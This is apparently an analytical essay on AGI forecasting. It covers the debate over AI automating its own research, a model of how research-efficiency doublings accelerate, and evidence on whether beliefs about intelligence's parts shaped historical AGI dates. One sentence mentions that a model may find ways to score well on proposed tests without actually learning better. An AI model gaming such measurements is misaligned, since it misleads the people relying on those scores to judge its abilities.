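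In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will soon be superhuman at engineering. He predicts cheaper models and much easier experiments, but not models "dramatically different in nature". Many parts of training are easy to optimize because a computer can measure them, such as the number of words a chip processes per second. Optimizing them would not necessarily lead to an idea like the transformer. Patel's examples, the transformer and reasoning models, only partly answer this argument. They show that a new method can be general, but people invented both, so the examples don't show that AI will find the next one.

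Tadepalli thinks the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything may depend on things outside a laboratory's control, such as collecting data about other kinds of work. Patel's partial reply draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering existing text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But the study measured how well models learn from text, so it provides little evidence about skills that people seldom write down, such as managing a difficult client for a year.

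One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measurement that a model can't cheat. Patel suggested several measurements, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would test general learning fairly well, but they don't cover everything people do at work, and a model may find ways to score well on them without learning any better.

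Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones. Patel agrees that the gap exists, but he thinks AI research belongs with the tasks that can be checked and will eventually close the gap. The three also argue that people and organizations will limit how quickly AI changes society. That could delay AI's effects for decades without delaying AGI itself.

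### Will the loop keep going?

Erdil doubts the loop itself. A company has limited computers and real data, so AI would have to keep finding ways to use them more efficiently, by many factors of ten in total, before it ran out of improvements. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years.

The disagreement is largely about one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Suppose research depends only on AI labor, and doubling software efficiency doubles the labor the same computers can supply. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the results are as follows.

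| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, so a modest difference in r separates an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress. The need to run experiments slows the loop further. If labor is raised to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need, the ten doublings at r = 2 take more than four years instead of 20 months.

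Kokotajlo replies that current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. This answers Patel's earlier worry about learning on the job, but it assumes the acceleration that Erdil doubts. Hanson's imaginary investors would also have wanted to know r. The public part of METR's report does not settle its value, because a year of faster progress can come from a feedback loop that is about to accelerate or from one that is about to fade.

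### What nobody has tested

Evidence now partly supports the premise that research ability can advance ahead of other abilities. Models can do a growing share of research work while still failing at many ordinary jobs. But Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

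So nobody can have observed the second premise operating at the scale the forecasts require. It would gain support if models improved faster on open-ended work, such as editing a video to a client's taste, once AI had done most of the research behind those models. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If the speed of progress has doubled on those tasks but stayed the same on everything else, Lambert's forecast fits the evidence better than Kokotajlo's. This will be hard to determine. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

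Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, so people can check his prediction within about a year. It will matter how much practice the AI needs, because winning after playing a game a million times would add little to what is already known. An AI that learned an unfamiliar game in an afternoon would have some of the ability that Patel found missing in 2025.

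## Did beliefs about parts produce the dates, or did something else?

Dwarkesh Patel explained that he moved his forecast several years earlier because he had decided that models could do AI research without being able to learn on the job. Most forecasters published a date and an opinion about intelligence without connecting them, so the opinion may not have produced the date. Many of the same dates could have come from faster computers, a need for funding, or the kind of person who goes into AI.

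### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that these rules could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

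Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. More than a third of each group (21 and 13) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. One explanation they considered is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass the researcher before retirement. If nearly everyone says "twenty years" for such reasons, beliefs about intelligence can't have much effect on the date.

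Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that their public spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster arrived at the date but none for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority", which appeared in 62 entries in that column, to mean that the forecaster was an expert. They agreed with Grace about the error. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Ben Goertzel was counted as a non-expert, and the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

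AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, then added a few new predictions, for a total of 65. It then sorted the forecasters by profession. Armstrong replaced his original comparison with one that used the same groups.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 (13 people) |
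| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 (16 people) |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 (6 people) |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 (6 people) |

The groups are small, but they appear to differ. The original claim has been corrected, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats it.

Very roughly, Armstrong and Sotala were comparing dates that rested on somebody's unexplained judgment with dates that came with other reasons. The two sets looked much the same. This may not mean that arguments make little difference to dates, because people who gave no argument may still have had one. Grace notes that whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes whether or not he mentions computing trends.

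### Optimists who became researchers

The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers looks like better evidence that beliefs about parts influenced the dates. Many AGI researchers of the time favored designs that combined existing methods, and someone who thinks the parts are nearly ready to assemble has a reason to expect AGI soon.

The gap could also come from who joins each field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose that, among people choosing a career, a quarter expect AGI within 20 years and half expect it within 40. If only the more optimistic half join the field, its members' median forecast is 20 years instead of 40, even though nobody has learned anything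 by joining.

AI Impacts estimates that selection could account for up to about two decades of difference between the forecasts of the two kinds of researcher, which would explain the whole gap. It can't rule out that the forecasts differed because AGI researchers knew more. Selection is also hard to separate from beliefs about parts, because a student may choose AGI research because the parts seem ready to assemble. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask people for their views before and after they chose a career.

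### When optimism was widespread

Muehlhauser places the peak of enthusiasm for human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The 1980s boom was mostly in expert systems that companies could sell. The MIRI collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three came from comparing trends in computing power with the brain.

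This fits poorly with the claim that beliefs about parts drove the forecasts. Expert systems depended on an unusually explicit division of intelligence into parts, and the industry was worth billions of dollars by 1988, yet hardly anyone published a date for AGI based on that division. Lenat and Feigenbaum came close with their 1987 schedule for human-level knowledge. That schedule is not among the three, so the collection has gaps.

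The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, five of the 65 forecasts are by the earliest AI scientists, 18 are by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 come from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had ties to both the futurists and Kruel, so people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

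Most early papers on AI gave no date, and people remember the few famous forecasts largely because they failed. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was too pessimistic about computers. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked how long he would have to wait for the programs Minsky was betting on. Pierce declined to make a forecast himself, so people don't quote him as a forecaster.

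If beliefs about intelligence determined how long people expected to wait, the wait should have changed when researchers moved from hand-written rules to statistical learning. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted about equally long waits. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was only 0.13. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they can't show much about longer changes. All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

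### Three famous predictions, graded

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed how believable each of several well-known predictions should have seemed when it was made, ignoring later events as far as possible, and then how it turned out.

The Dartmouth proposal did very well on the first question and very badly on the second. Its organizers had as much relevant experience as anyone alive, and they had divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organizers were confident because they had often succeeded by making a simple model of something complicated and then improving it. If so, their confidence came more from past success than from a theory of intelligence, although modeling one feature at a time assumes that the features are separable. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this explanation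 is subjective.

Hubert Dreyfus had the opposite result. In 1965 he was an outsider contradicting the experts, so readers had good reason to doubt him. But in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged him right about a great deal, often for the right reasons, though they faulted him for taking his conclusions to extremes. Language models have since made his doubts about everyday language look much less prescient.

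Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgments of them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 percent was impressive for such specific claims. But reviews commissioned by Kurzweil had given him much higher scores, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, so they advised trusting his computing trends more than his judgment. The exercise did not test his date for AGI, or his later argument that researchers would model the brain one region at a time.

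These grades measure accuracy, not influence. Dreyfus gave no date for AGI, and he could have been right about hand-written rules even if his holism didn't affect anyone else's date.

### A survey that asked about methods and dates

Müller and Bostrom tested for influence more directly in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than beating people at every task.

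Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents choose from a list the approaches that might contribute most. They wanted to see, for example, whether people who thought a machine needed a body would expect a longer wait. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience (42 percent each), artificial neural networks (40 percent) and faster hardware (37 percent). Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

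The four groups also had different backgrounds but gave similar median dates: 2040 for people at two AGI conferences, 2048 for those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both Greek AI researchers and the most-cited researchers in the field. Nearly half of the AGI group, but none of the most-cited researchers, chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software).

This result counts against a strong influence, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Respondents could tick several approaches, and ticking "neural networks" doesn't reveal whether someone thinks vision and reasoning need separate inventions. The dates also varied enormously. A few people chose years so remote that the standard deviation of the 50 percent dates was 153 years. Suppose half of the 163 people who gave such a date had chosen a particular approach. The difference between the two halves'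 average dates would have a standard error of

153 × 2 ÷ √163 ≈ 24 years,

so a comparison of averages would probably miss a real difference of 20 years. Comparing medians would be less vulnerable to this problem.

### Hardware, money and definitions

Hardware trends explain some dates better than beliefs about modules do, most clearly Moravec's and Waltz's forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s. But forecasters can derive an AGI date from a computing trend only if they assume that more computation will eventually supply every ability. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", work that more effort and money can finish, from insight, which nobody can schedule. They complain that forecasters who rely on computing trends often fail to show that AGI needs only grind. Those forecasters have therefore taken a position on whether the abilities need separate inventions, even if they never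 mention it.

Money gives people a reason to name early dates. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when funding was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing the most in AI today often announce the earliest dates, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders also know the most about the next generation of models, and have been among the most accurate about recent progress despite being too optimistic.

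The pressure to say something exciting may make public forecasts about ten years earlier. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys differed clearly. Some of that difference must come from who chooses to speak in public. Incentives also can't easily explain why two people with the same incentives disagree by decades.

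The definition of the goal can have a larger effect. Müller and Bostrom report a poll from a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. Of those who answered, 19 percent expected machines to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" within 50 years, and 41 percent answered "never". But on another question, 49 percent expected people to understand the brain's basic operations well enough by then to simulate human thought. The word "every" may have made the first goal seem much harder, as "every occupation" may have in later surveys.

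Definitions don't explain why forecasts have recently moved so much. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that dates on prediction platforms often move soon after a company releases a major model. They also report that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and use the same data and definitions often reach very different conclusions.

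### Same view, different date

Beliefs about parts don't seem to have determined the dates, since people with similar beliefs gave different ones. Goertzel and Yann LeCun both proposed modular minds, but Goertzel expected a shorter wait. Minsky still believed in a mind of many parts long after he had given up his early optimism.

Good is another example. Muehlhauser quotes his central guesses for an advanced AI as 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. The wait stayed near twenty years, which looks more like habit than a conclusion from his argument about lizards and babies.

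People with different beliefs can also arrive at the same date. Goertzel and Kurzweil both came to favor a date around 2029, although Goertzel was working from a design for a mind and Kurzweil from a trend in computing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 poll, the median dates for AI experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, although many of the superforecasters presumably have no theory of intelligence.

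These cases show that believing intelligence has parts neither determines a forecaster's date nor is necessary for reaching one, though it could still be one influence among several. Goertzel and LeCun disagree about whether the modules need new discoveries, and their views on that question match their dates much better than a general belief in modules does. But saying that something needs a discovery nobody has made is already close to saying it will take a long time, so the belief is hard to separate from the date.

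A disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward HLMI, not how fast they expect the scores to rise. At the time, Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031, while Erdil expected it to take several decades. Two forecasters can therefore expect similar benchmark scores but predict different dates for AGI because they disagree about whether the abilities tested represent the rest of intelligence.

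### When the view and the date changed together

The best evidence comes from people who wrote down their reasoning and later changed both their view and their date. Patel did this in 2026. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem may have made him more optimistic before he had an argument for an earlier AGI date, but he named the premise he had replaced, and the earlier date follows from the new one.

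A published calculation can make a forecast date look feasible without having produced it. Turing, for example, had already predicted success in about fifty years when he used that figure to calculate that the job would need sixty programmers.

| Forecast or pattern | Evidence that a belief about parts affected the date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987 | They multiplied a number of facts by the time needed for each | Stated reasoning |
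| Hanson, 2012 | He extrapolated from progress in separate subfields | Stated reasoning |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | She listed separate sub-problems and training horizons among her reasons | Stated reasoning |
| Patel, 2026 | He replaced a premise and changed his date | Stated reasoning |
| Minsky, 1967 | He listed compartments that machines had entered, but calculated nothing | Stated reasoning, incomplete |
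| AGI researchers and other AI researchers | Their median dates differ by 18 years | Correlation |
| "Every task" and "every occupation", 2023 | The median dates differ by 69 years | Correlation |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | They cited existing programs and the speed of research, not a theory of parts | Conjecture |
| Dartmouth, 1955 | Armstrong and colleagues inferred the organizers' reasons | Conjecture |

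Even forecasters who state their reasoning seldom show how much a belief moved the date. Ajeya Cotra's model is an exception, because anyone can change one input and see how the date shifts. Between 2020 and 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had become more confident that training on short tasks would be enough. The short-horizon hypothesis needs about 300 times less computation than the medium-horizon one. At the growth rate she originally expected, 3.6-fold a year, computation would take about four and a half years to grow 300-fold. So even a complete switch from one hypothesis to the other would explain less than half of the ten-year change, and the rest came from her other reasons.
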